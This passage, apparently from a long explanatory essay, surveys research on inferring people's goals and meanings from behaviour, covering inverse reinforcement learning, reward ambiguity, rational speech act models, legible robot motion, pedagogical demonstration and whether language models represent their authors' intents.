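Because the weights can take any value, IRL can find combinations of preferences that nobody thought to list, but it can't find a preference that none of the features measures. Suppose an expert drives along the coast for the view, and no feature measures the view. If the coast road has few stop signs, IRL may infer that the expert prefers to avoid stop signs.

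One method, *apprenticeship learning*, can do without the right weights. It adds up how much of each feature the expert typically encounters, and looks for behaviour with nearly the same totals. Call these totals μ for the learner and μ* for the expert. The learner's total reward is w·μ and the expert's is w·μ*. If the totals differ by no more than ε, and the weights have a length of at most one, then

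|w·μ − w·μ*| ≤ ε

This holds for every such set of weights, including the expert's real one. The learner therefore matches the expert's behaviour, and does almost as well by the expert's own standards, without having learned the goal behind it. The guarantee covers the city where the totals match. In another city, where speed limits and stop signs are correlated differently, the wrong weights could make the learner choose the wrong roads.

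### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle the reward

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, citing a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on this ambiguity, points out that a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. If every action earns the same reward of zero, no choice is better than another, so all behaviour is optimal.

The exp(βQ) rule excludes this explanation, because it implies that somebody who wants nothing would turn left and right equally often. But it introduces a smaller ambiguity, because only the product βQ affects behaviour. A careful walker who mildly prefers the library acts exactly like a careless one who badly wants to get there.

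*Reward shaping* produces another set of rewards that behaviour can't separate. Imagine a walker who feels five units of dread on entering a tunnel and five units of relief on leaving it. On any walk that starts and ends outside, the two cancel, so this walker chooses the same routes as somebody who doesn't mind tunnels. More generally, one can assign every place *s* a number Φ(s) and pay the walker an extra

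Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each step from *s* to *s′*. Over a whole walk, everything cancels except the numbers for the first and last places. If all the destinations have the same number, the extra payments add the same amount to every option at a junction, and even a noisy walker's choices stay the same.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse problem. It treats a person as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Somebody who wants to reach the library and plans sensibly will make the same turns as somebody who wants to avoid it and always does whatever serves that wish worst. In the formula, β and Q both change sign, so βQ stays the same.

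In the town with two destinations, an anti-rational walker heading for the station turns left 88% of the time, as often as a sensible walker heading for the library. An observer who thinks the two kinds of walker are equally common learns nothing about the destination, however many turns they watch. If the observer thinks 1% of walkers are anti-rational, repeated left turns can bring the probability of the library close to 99% but never above it.

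People dismiss the anti-rational walker at once, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and reversing the signs of both makes the program hardly any longer.

Other absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. One is that the person wants nothing and has a planner that produces their actual behaviour whatever the reward. Another is that they are perfectly rational and want only to do what they are doing at each moment. Both explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, and every correct explanation must contain enough information to produce that behaviour.

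A realistic explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Their argument for this greater complexity is informal, unlike their proofs about the absurd explanations. Those proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that describes the true explanation in a single symbol.

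The proofs assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Without some assumption about the planner, an assistant can't choose a safe compromise, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

### What narrows the possibilities

Some of these ambiguities need better data, and others need an assumption:

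| Rival explanation | What would exclude it |
|---|---|
| The walker wants nothing | Assuming that such a person would turn at random |
| The walker dreads entering tunnels and enjoys leaving them | A destination inside a tunnel |
| The walker avoids hills, but this town is flat | Watching the same person in a hilly town |
| The walker is anti-rational and wants the opposite | Only an assumption about how people plan |

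Asking the walker wouldn't remove the need for the last assumption, because an answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational walker would presumably give the answer that served them worst. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational.

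IRL methods usually add a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. *Maximum-margin* methods look for a reward under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, and can allow for some mistakes by the expert. *Maximum-entropy* methods match the expert's feature totals and assume as little else as possible. In a predictable environment, this gives each complete route a probability proportional to exp(w·f), where *f* is the route's feature totals. These rules yield a definite answer, but the fact that a rule selects a reward is not evidence that the demonstrator has it.

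Another approach is to learn how people plan from examples in which their goals are already known. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes somebody who can reach the grocer's by two equally short routes but always goes north first, through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work, which lies to the south-east. An observer who assumes only that people walk efficiently would miss this, because east is an equally good start for either destination.

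Elhadad and colleagues train a separate imitator for each goal, then infer the goal of a new path from which imitator predicts it best. In a small grid with two goals and habits like these, all three imitation methods they tried identified every goal from the first 20% to 40% of the path. A method that learned efficient behaviour by trial and error did no better than chance. When the demonstrators took the shortest paths without such habits, that method was often more accurate than the imitators.

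In this method, the imitators supply P(actions | goal), which a planner supplies in ordinary inverse planning. But training them requires demonstrations labelled with their goals, and ordinary speech recordings have no such labels.

### Programs in place of a list of goals

Many intentions are hard to describe as a destination or a set of weights. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, describe them as short computer programs. In one task, someone shows a robot how to put utensils upright in a pot in order of size, without telling it the rule. Seeing only a spatula and then a brush go in would be consistent with sorting by size, working from left to right or picking up the utensils in no particular order.

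A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, uses one to three demonstrations to write several programs that might explain them. A planner then evaluates the demonstrations under each program. A program scores badly if the demonstrator's strategy would have been a poor way to achieve the program's goal, if the movements don't satisfy its conditions, or if it is so vague that many other demonstrations would have fitted it equally well. The vision-language model uses the scores to write better programs, and the robot applies the best one to a new scene.

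Zandonati and colleagues tested this method on two-dimensional puzzles and a real robot arm. In new layouts with new objects, it succeeded more often than systems in which a vision-language model planned without this scoring, by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. This is evidence that the scoring helped, since both kinds of system had a vision-language model to interpret the scene.

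The robot had to learn only what to do, because its planner could already pick things up, move them and put them down. The language model also made the search manageable by suggesting common human aims, such as sorting by size, and so supplied some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. Such models get much of their knowledge from imitating human writing, so imitation probably contributed a good deal to this system's success at inferring goals.

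Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, also infer programs, but these describe routines instead of goals. For example, we can predict that a pedestrian waiting at a crossing will walk when the light turns green, even if we don't know where they are going. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour so far. Each program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the other actions, which allows for occasional departures from the routine. It then weights the programs using Bayes' rule and combines the predictions of the most likely ones.

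In one illustration, a household robot picks up a toy. It could be tidying the bedroom or moving toys to the living-room chairs, so ROTE keeps both possibilities. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, ROTE selects the second routine and predicts that the robot will move the next toy to the chairs too.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks and in a household simulator. ROTE predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, which included behavioural cloning and a system that combined inverse planning with goals suggested by a language model. In the grid world, it also predicted human players' actions about as well as other people did.

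The grid world's artificial players followed ten routines that the researchers had written as programs, which must have helped a method that looks for programs. The method had no such built-in advantage with the human players or with the household robots, which a language model controlled. Those results suggest that much behaviour is predictable without a theory of what anyone wants.

However, a routine doesn't capture the reason for the behaviour, so the program for the crossing would fail to predict a pedestrian who sees a friend on this side of the road and turns back. Accenting whichever word nobody has said yet is the same kind of routine.

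### Comparison with behavioural cloning

Zandonati and colleagues say that cloning typically needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations of a robot task, while their method needs one to three. An inverse planner has less to learn from demonstrations because it starts with a model of the environment and a way to achieve goals in it. Cloning can also work with few examples on simple tasks. In Elhadad and colleagues' grid, cloned policies needed only seven demonstrations per goal, while the trial-and-error method used for comparison needed about 200,000 steps of practice.

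Inverse planning has a clearer advantage over cloning in a new layout. A clone's small errors lead it into situations that the demonstrator never faced, where it makes larger errors. An inverse planner that has found the right goal can work out a new route, as Zandonati and colleagues' robot did when the objects changed. Elhadad and colleagues didn't test whether their cloned policies could recognise goals in a new environment. Those policies had learned paths but not how to find them, so there would be little reason to expect them to recognise goals if a wall had moved.

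A clone does most of its computing during training and then acts quickly. Elhadad and colleagues trained a clone for each goal in about five seconds and needed no planning to recognise a goal afterwards. Inverse planning has to consider what people with different goals would do, often while the person being observed is still acting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program took an average of 0.9 seconds per move in the maze and 28 seconds in the computer break-in. This was much faster than the standard method, which spent 55 minutes preparing for the maze. Jha and colleagues offer routines as a compromise, since running a short program takes little computing once ROTE has found it.

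Inverse planning can do more harm than cloning if its model of the demonstrator is wrong. Suppose the stranger is going to the station but has misread the map and thinks left is the shorter way. A clone that learned from this person would repeat the detour. After two turns, an inverse planner with β = 2 would assign a 98% probability to the library being the goal, and an assistant that acted on this would efficiently take the stranger to the wrong place. Watching more turns would raise that probability further. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise warn that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

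Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program handled several kinds of mismatch, but not all. In the block game, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the players used a much cruder method to judge how close they were to finishing. Part of the fall occurred because the players behaved more randomly, which would have made their goals hard to infer with any model.

A developer might use inverse planning to label speech recordings with the intents behind them, then train a voice on the labels. In Breen and colleagues' experiments, unprompted speakers didn't reliably make a correction sound different from an ordinary answer. If the developer assumed that speakers do, which is reasonable because speakers generally want to be understood, the system would label many real corrections as ordinary answers, and the voice would learn from those wrong labels.

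## Behaviour designed to be understood

Someone walking alone to the library turns left because the library is that way. If they are leading a friend there, they may choose the turning that shows the friend soonest that they aren't going to the station, even if that route is slightly longer. Speech is nearly always like the second case. Under Grice's definition of meaning, speakers want listeners to recognise what they intend, so they have a reason to make it recognisable.

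Behaviour that people shape for an observer should help a learner, because it contains more evidence of their intent. A learner who knows about the shaping can also draw conclusions from what the person chose not to do. Experiments strongly support the first benefit, but the evidence for the second is weaker. A learner who wrongly assumes that someone is trying to be understood can do worse than one who never considers the possibility.

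### A listener who reasons about the speaker's choices

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation now called the *rational speech act* model. Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker has to pick out one of them with a single word.

A *literal listener* considers only which objects the word is true of. "Blue" is true of two objects, so the listener gives each a probability of one half.

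The *speaker* prefers words that are more likely to lead a literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" would always work and "blue" would work half the time, so the speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally ambiguous, so the speaker uses each half the time.

A *pragmatic listener* hears "blue" and asks which object would have led the speaker to say it:

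P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.60

The word is equally true of both blue objects, but the listener now favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

In general, if *m* is the meaning, *u* the utterance and c(u) the effort of saying it, the speaker and the pragmatic listener follow

S(u | m) ∝ exp(λ [log L₀(m | u) − c(u)])

L₁(m | u) ∝ P(m) S(u | m)

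where L₀ is the literal listener. The number λ does the same job as β in inverse planning. It was 1 in the example, and at λ = 4 the listener would be 89% sure of the square. One can also repeat the process, with a speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener, and so on.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use, and another bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group guessed the object after hearing a word they didn't know, which measured how likely people thought each object was without useful information. The model's predictions correlated with the speaker group's bets at 0.98 and with the listener group's at 0.99. Some of those predictions were easy, such as that "green" doesn't mean a blue circle. Without the predictions of 0% and 100%, the listener correlation was 0.87, which is still high for a model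 this simple.

### Stress as protection against mishearing

Stressing a word doesn't change which objects it is true of, so a literal listener would ignore the stress. Bergen and Goodman (2014), in *The strategic use of noise in pragmatic reasoning*, propose that stress gets its meaning from a physical effect. A stressed word is louder and longer, so the listener is less likely to mishear it. Speakers make this effort when mishearing would matter, and listeners can work out why they made it.

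In Bergen and Goodman's main example, someone asks who went to the movies and hears "BOB went to the movies." Listeners usually take this to mean that only Bob went. Bergen and Goodman assume that listeners mishear 1% of unstressed words and 0.5% of stressed ones. If the speaker knows that Alice stayed at home, a listener who hears "Alice" instead of "Bob" will believe something the speaker knows is false. If the speaker isn't sure about Alice, the same mistake is less serious, because she may have gone too. The better-informed speaker therefore has slightly more reason to stress "Bob". This small difference grows as speakers and listeners anticipate each other, until the stress clearly conveys that Alice didn't go.

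The same model explains why the position of the accent matters. "John introduced MARY to Bill" suggests that he introduced nobody else to Bill, while "John introduced Mary to BILL" suggests that he introduced her to nobody else. "I PASSED the test" suggests that the speaker didn't get top marks, because the speaker has made sure that nobody mishears "passed" as "aced".

Bergen and Goodman don't model corrections, but their reasoning extends to them. Suppose a colleague is 95% sure that the next word will be "assistant", and the speaker says "manager". If the word is unstressed, what reaches the colleague's ear fits "manager" ten times as well as "assistant", and if it is stressed, a hundred times as well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the colleague settles on "manager":

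| What the colleague expects | "Manager" unstressed | "Manager" stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Either word equally | 91% | 99% |
| "Assistant", with 95% confidence | 34% | 84% |

Stress helps far more when the listener expects the wrong word. This would explain why people stress corrections, and it suggests that they stress corrections more than answers to open questions. In Breen and colleagues' study, speakers did so only when they were aware of the ambiguity. They also lowered the pitch, which protecting the word against noise doesn't explain.

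The theory leaves out much of what linguists have found about focus. In "John doesn't READ books", the accent falls on "read" by default, not because the listener might mishear it. The theory doesn't cover the choice between falling and rising pitch. Wolof speakers mark focus without prosody, so noise can't be the whole reason languages mark it. Bergen and Goodman ran no experiment and relied on intuitions about examples. English speakers may simply have learned a convention that an accent marks the contrasted word, even if the convention began as a way to be heard.

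### Movement that reveals its goal

Robot designers face a similar choice when people will be watching the robot move. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement. A movement is *predictable* if an observer who knows the goal would have expected it, which means P(movement | goal) is high. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement, which means P(goal | movement) is high.

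If two cups stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right, the straight path is the most predictable, but for much of the way it could lead to either cup. A path that swings out to the right is longer but makes the goal clear sooner.

To score legibility, one averages the probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the course of the movement, with more weight on the early part. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and some made-up probabilities, the two paths compare as follows:

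| Path | After a quarter | Halfway | After three quarters | At the end | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Curved | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested increasingly exaggerated paths on people new to the robot. Exaggeration made the goal easier to infer up to a point, but beyond that people became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. This makes sense if observers work out goals by inverse planning, because a path that would be a poor way to reach any goal is weak evidence for all of them.

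### Showing and doing

People also change what they do when somebody needs to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 people move through a small grid to one of three goals. They paid the first group for reaching the goal, and the second according to how well a partner who would see only their moves could find it. One goal was above another on the right-hand side. Going up first or right first took equally long to reach the upper goal, but going right first would initially look like a route to the lower one, so going up first was more informative. On trials where the route could make this difference, the second group chose the more informative route an average of 1.82 times out of three, and the first group 1.05 times.

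In a second experiment, 60 other people were asked to convey a set of rules. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either harmless or carried a two-point penalty. All the participants knew which colours were harmless and earned points for reaching the goal. Half of them also knew that another person would watch them and then apply what they had learned to a different grid.

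People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it took detours across several harmless colours, and some went back and forth between them. The showing group returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. The two groups earned about the same number of points, because stepping on harmless tiles did not reduce the score.

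These detours resolve an ambiguity in ordinary behaviour. If somebody never steps on orange, they may be avoiding it, or orange may just not be on their way. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out a related ambiguity in demonstrations, which can't show on their own whether the person gave a feature low priority on purpose or wasn't paying attention to it. A person who wants to teach has a reason to remove such doubts.

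Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. It learned the tiles' penalties better from showing than from doing. But the researchers had allowed a positive reward only for the goal. Without that restriction, the program might have attributed the looping to people enjoying orange tiles.

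Human observers benefited too. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) had people watch the recordings from the tile experiment and asked them which colours were safe. Watching a demonstrator who had been showing raised the odds of a right answer by about 50%. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by only 14%. That instruction didn't help significantly more with recordings of showing than with recordings of doing, so it may partly have made people watch more carefully. Most of the benefit came from the demonstrator's behaviour, and much less came from the observer's knowing its purpose.

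The same paper describes a clearer case of behaviour that depends on being interpreted. Green tiles sometimes carried a player over the next tile, and players lost ten points on red tiles. The green tiles worked three times in four in rounds where they were strong, and one time in four in rounds where they were weak. Players who wanted to convey that the green tiles were strong attempted risky jumps over red tiles more often. An observer who only counts successes and failures would take a failed jump as evidence that the tiles were weak, but one who reasons that nobody would have tried the jump with a weak tile can still infer that they were strong.

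### Misjudging whether somebody is teaching

A learner often can't tell whether a demonstrator is trying to be informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to assume teaching where there is none or to miss it where it exists.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, someone who isn't teaching takes each route half the time, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden at the start, and the robot sees a person take the pavement.

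| Is the person teaching? | What the robot assumes | Robot's probability that grass is allowed | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No teaching | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yes | Teaching | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No teaching | 1/3 | 0 |
| No | Teaching | 0 | 1/3 |

A robot that fails to recognise when a person is teaching it will be less certain than it could be, while one that mistakenly treats ordinary behaviour as teaching will be more certain than the evidence justifies.

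Milli and Dragan prove that the order holds in any task where the person and the learner share the same payoff. If U(person, assumption) is that payoff, then

U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, none) ≥ U(none, none) ≥ U(none, teaching)

The outer two inequalities hold because a learner that responds as well as possible to the person's real behaviour can't do better by assuming something else. The middle one holds because a teacher adjusts to a learner who expects no teaching, and by definition does at least as well as someone who doesn't adjust. A learner that fails to recognise teaching therefore never does worse than one that assumes teaching when there is none.

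They then tested all four combinations on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. Inferences were significantly worse when the learner wrongly assumed teaching than when it missed real teaching, as the proof predicts. But even when people were teaching, the learner that expected it was slightly less accurate than the one that didn't, though the difference was not significant.

Part of the explanation is that people teach inconsistently. A model of teaching fit better than a model of ordinary behaviour for only 70.0% of the people in the showing group. In simulations where only that share of people taught, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching dropped to 90%, while the other learner's hardly changed. The learner that expected teaching would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

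A better model of people might seem the obvious remedy, but Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour, which predicted people's moves much better, didn't improve the learner's inferences. They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring the goal behind it. Their proof uses nine made-up observations, which could just as well be recordings of the booking sentence:

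| What the speaker is correcting | Only "manager" stressed | Both words stressed | Only "flight" stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The assistant" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "A hotel" | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A model that reproduces these frequencies exactly gives each kind of speaker a one-in-three chance of stressing both words. If the learner assumes the two corrections are equally common, it will be undecided when it hears both words stressed. A less accurate model raises that chance to two in three, but only for people correcting "a hotel". It predicts the recordings less well, but it leads the learner to favour "a hotel" by two to one, which is the right ratio.

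The less accurate model does better here only because its error cancels an error in the starting probabilities, which don't reflect that corrections of "a hotel" are in fact twice as common. With the right starting probabilities, the exact model would do better. More generally, when no model is exact, better predictions need not mean better guesses about a person's goal, because a model is also scored on predicting things the person would do whatever their goal.

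A listener who treats every accent as deliberate makes the same kind of mistake as someone who imagines a teacher, because some accents fall on a word by default or come from a narrator's habits. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) proposes that listeners avoid such mistakes by keeping separate beliefs about each partner, including how that partner usually expresses a message and how reliably they do so. After hearing enough of one narrator, a listener could learn to discount an accent the narrator puts on every "I".

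### Copying the exaggeration

A plain imitator can learn to exaggerate without learning that exaggeration helps observers. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained several systems to make a simulated arm reach for one of two blocks. The demonstrations ranged from clear to deliberately ambiguous. All the systems reached the right block every time, but they differed in how far they kept away from the wrong one on the way there, with more weight on the early part of the movement:

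| System | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitator | 1.54 | 3.05 |
| Earlier system that favours legible paths | 1.97 | 3.85 |
| Shi and colleagues' system | 1.96 | 3.88 |
| Most legible demonstrations | 2.02 | 3.94 |

The figures are for one of the two blocks, and higher scores mean clearer separation. The plain imitator had learned to reproduce a mixture of paths, which was its task. Shi and colleagues' system also received an explicit estimate of how likely an observer would be to guess the right block at each point, along with a setting for how legible to be. At the least legible setting, the arm hides its goal for as long as possible. No people watched these movements, so the scores depend on the researchers' assumptions about observers.

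Learning to exaggerate is also different from learning when to do it. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained only to imitate reproduced the full range of demonstrated paths, whether or not the robot's goal was ambiguous. A system steered towards legibility took wide curves even when the other object was too far away to cause confusion. The researchers therefore added a separate test, which draws an ellipse around the route and selects a legible path only if another goal lies inside it.

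The imitator couldn't have learned this from its data, because a program generated the curves regardless of whether anyone might be confused. Human demonstrators would presumably exaggerate more when two goals were close together, and an imitator could learn to do the same if it could observe both goals. It would still exaggerate in an empty room, unless the demonstrations included unwatched movements and the input indicated whether anyone was there.

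Infants seem more selective about what they copy. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Király and colleagues in which an adult switched on a light by touching it with their head. When the adult had first engaged the infant's attention, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands were free than if they were holding a blanket. When the adult had ignored the infant, the researchers found no such difference. Ho and colleagues explain this as reasoning about teaching. An adult who has free hands, uses their head anyway and makes sure the infant is watching probably wants to convey that the head matters.

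If accents protect words from mishearing, one could similarly test a voice by changing how well its listener can hear. A speaker who wants a colleague to catch "manager" has reason to stress it harder on a crackling phone line, and to repeat it if the colleague still hears "assistant". A voice that has learned only which word to stress will say the sentence the same way however clear the line is.

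## Whether a good enough imitator must model the goal

A voice that adjusted its stress to how well its listener could hear would probably keep track of what the speaker wanted the listener to understand. Some researchers think that good enough imitation will produce such a system by itself, because the best way to predict people with goals is to model those goals. Others think that no amount of training on surface behaviour could teach a system what speakers mean.

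### Why prediction might require planning

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gives a short version of the argument that imitators will plan. With its steps spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People's decisions come from planning towards goals.
2. Predicting those decisions accurately in new situations requires something with the structure of that planning.
3. Training favours compact solutions, and a planner is more compact than a list of what people did.
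4. A good enough imitator therefore contains an approximate planner.

An imitator of walkers in a town with 100 junctions and 20 destinations could store the usual turn for every combination of junction and destination, 2,000 entries in all, or it could store a map and a rule for finding short routes. If a street closes, the stored turns still lead into the barrier, but an imitator with the map and rule finds a way round, as people do. Training on recordings that include closures therefore penalises the stored list. The recordings don't state where anyone is going, so the imitator also has to guess the destination from the walk so far, much as an inverse planner does.

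Each premise can fail. Some behaviour doesn't come from planning, such as accents that fall on a word by default. If no street ever closes in the recordings, a model that has memorised the turns and one that plans the route make the same predictions and get the same penalty. A preference for compactness can also favour a shortcut over the real reason, since "accent whichever word nobody has said yet" is a much shorter rule than any account of what a colleague has got wrong. Krueger adds that people may know things the imitator doesn't, in which case its solution may look very different from theirs.

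### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke, so understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. Text contains only *form*, their term for the observable side of language. Form includes movements of the mouth as well as marks on a page, so the objection would also apply to a system trained only on recordings of speech.

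In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place.

The octopus's imitation goes unnoticed while the other speaker is chatting about her day. When she describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise that it has seen before, and she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to.

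Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces the dispute back to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that if understanding means linking form to intent, as Bender and Koller propose, a system with access only to form fails by definition. That is fair about the definition, but their octopus thought experiment also makes a prediction about behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, summarises it as the claim that the octopus's shallow understanding must show once the questions become complicated enough.

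That prediction is about matching, and it is testable. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models give sensible advice about bears, but developers train them on much more than plain text, including images and people's ratings of their answers, so their success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

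Another reply is that text contains more than form. Bender and Koller imagine a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub and must then run a program, without ever having seen what any program does. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

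Replies in recorded conversations could similarly show what a correction was for. A definition can't settle whether a learner can discover by itself that such replies are informative, because that is a question about training.

Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus couldn't rely on memory, because people keep forming new intents and it would have to store infinitely many responses. But if memorising can't work, there is more pressure on a learner to find the structure that produces the responses, which is the argument for Krueger's planner.

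The booking sentence is also an easier case than the catapult. The octopus can't know what a coconut is, but it would have received the colleague's previous remark through the cable, and that remark is most of the reason for stressing "manager".

### Language models as models of their authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, takes a middle position. A person with certain beliefs and desires intends to communicate something and writes text that expresses it. A model trained on the text never observes that intention. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions while predicting the next word, and that these representations affect what the models write.

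Andreas illustrates this with a small artificial encyclopedia. One type of author believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the last type believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 articles without author labels.

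Identifying the author would still improve the network's predictions. Suppose the two sets are equally large and share no statements. An author who believes both has a 1 in 32 chance of drawing the first five statements all from A, so after five such statements the probability that the author believes only A is about 97%. After reading five statements of each article, a perfect guesser would identify the author about 98% of the time. A probe of the network's internal state at the fifth token was also right 98% of the time, so on these assumptions the network had kept nearly all the available information about the author. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for articles by A authors, the network wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

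The network as a whole has neither set of beliefs. It can write like any of the three authors, depending on its internal state. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network represents an author's goal and that this representation has some influence on the output, but not the claim that the network pursues the goal.

Andreas finds similar results in other researchers' studies of larger models. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. This is only limited evidence about hidden intent, because a reviewer's opinion is usually stated in the text. Stephanie Lin and colleagues gave a language model questions that people often answer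 wrongly online. It answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompt can therefore determine which kind of writer the model imitates, though the model still got 42% of the questions wrong when imitating the professor.

In all these cases, the hidden property persists throughout the text. Working out the author of an encyclopedia article improves predictions throughout the rest of the article. The reason for a corrective accent may matter for only one sentence, so the imitation objective rewards learning it only weakly. Andreas's argument is therefore more convincing for a writer's opinions or general aims than for the momentary intent behind an accent.

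### Reading meaning from the probabilities of text

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, ask whether someone who knew only the probability of every text could work out which sentences entail which. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true whenever the first is. "The manager booked a return flight" entails "The manager booked a flight", but not the reverse. This replaces the question of understanding with one that they can answer by proof.

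They begin with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose the manager is equally likely to have booked a return or a single ticket, and that three of the available sentences are true in each case. A speaker says two sentences in a row:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The manager booked a return flight | The manager booked a flight | 1/18 |
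| The manager booked a return flight | The manager booked a return flight | 1/18 |
| The manager booked a flight | The manager booked a return flight | 1/18 |
| The manager booked a flight | The manager booked a flight | 1/9 |

A speaker who has said "a return flight" is as likely to add "a flight" as to repeat "a return flight", because both are certain to be true. But a speaker who has said "a flight" is more likely to repeat it than to add "a return flight", because the ticket might be a single. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that for these speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when p(*xy*) = p(*xx*), meaning that *y* is as likely to follow *x* as a repeat of *x* is.

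Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses speakers who follow Grice's later principles of conversation. These speakers prefer sentences that tell the listener more and cost less effort to say, as in the rational speech act model. For them, *x* entails *y* exactly when

p(*xy*) / p(*x* END) = p(*yy*) / p(*y* END)

where END means that the speaker stops. Each side compares going on to say *y* with stopping. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself.

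The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are perfect and that listeners absorb everything the first time, so speakers gain nothing by repeating themselves. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting how often sentences occur would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as much text. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on how likely people are to say the same sentence twice. People rarely do, so a model can estimate this probability badly with almost no effect on its training loss.

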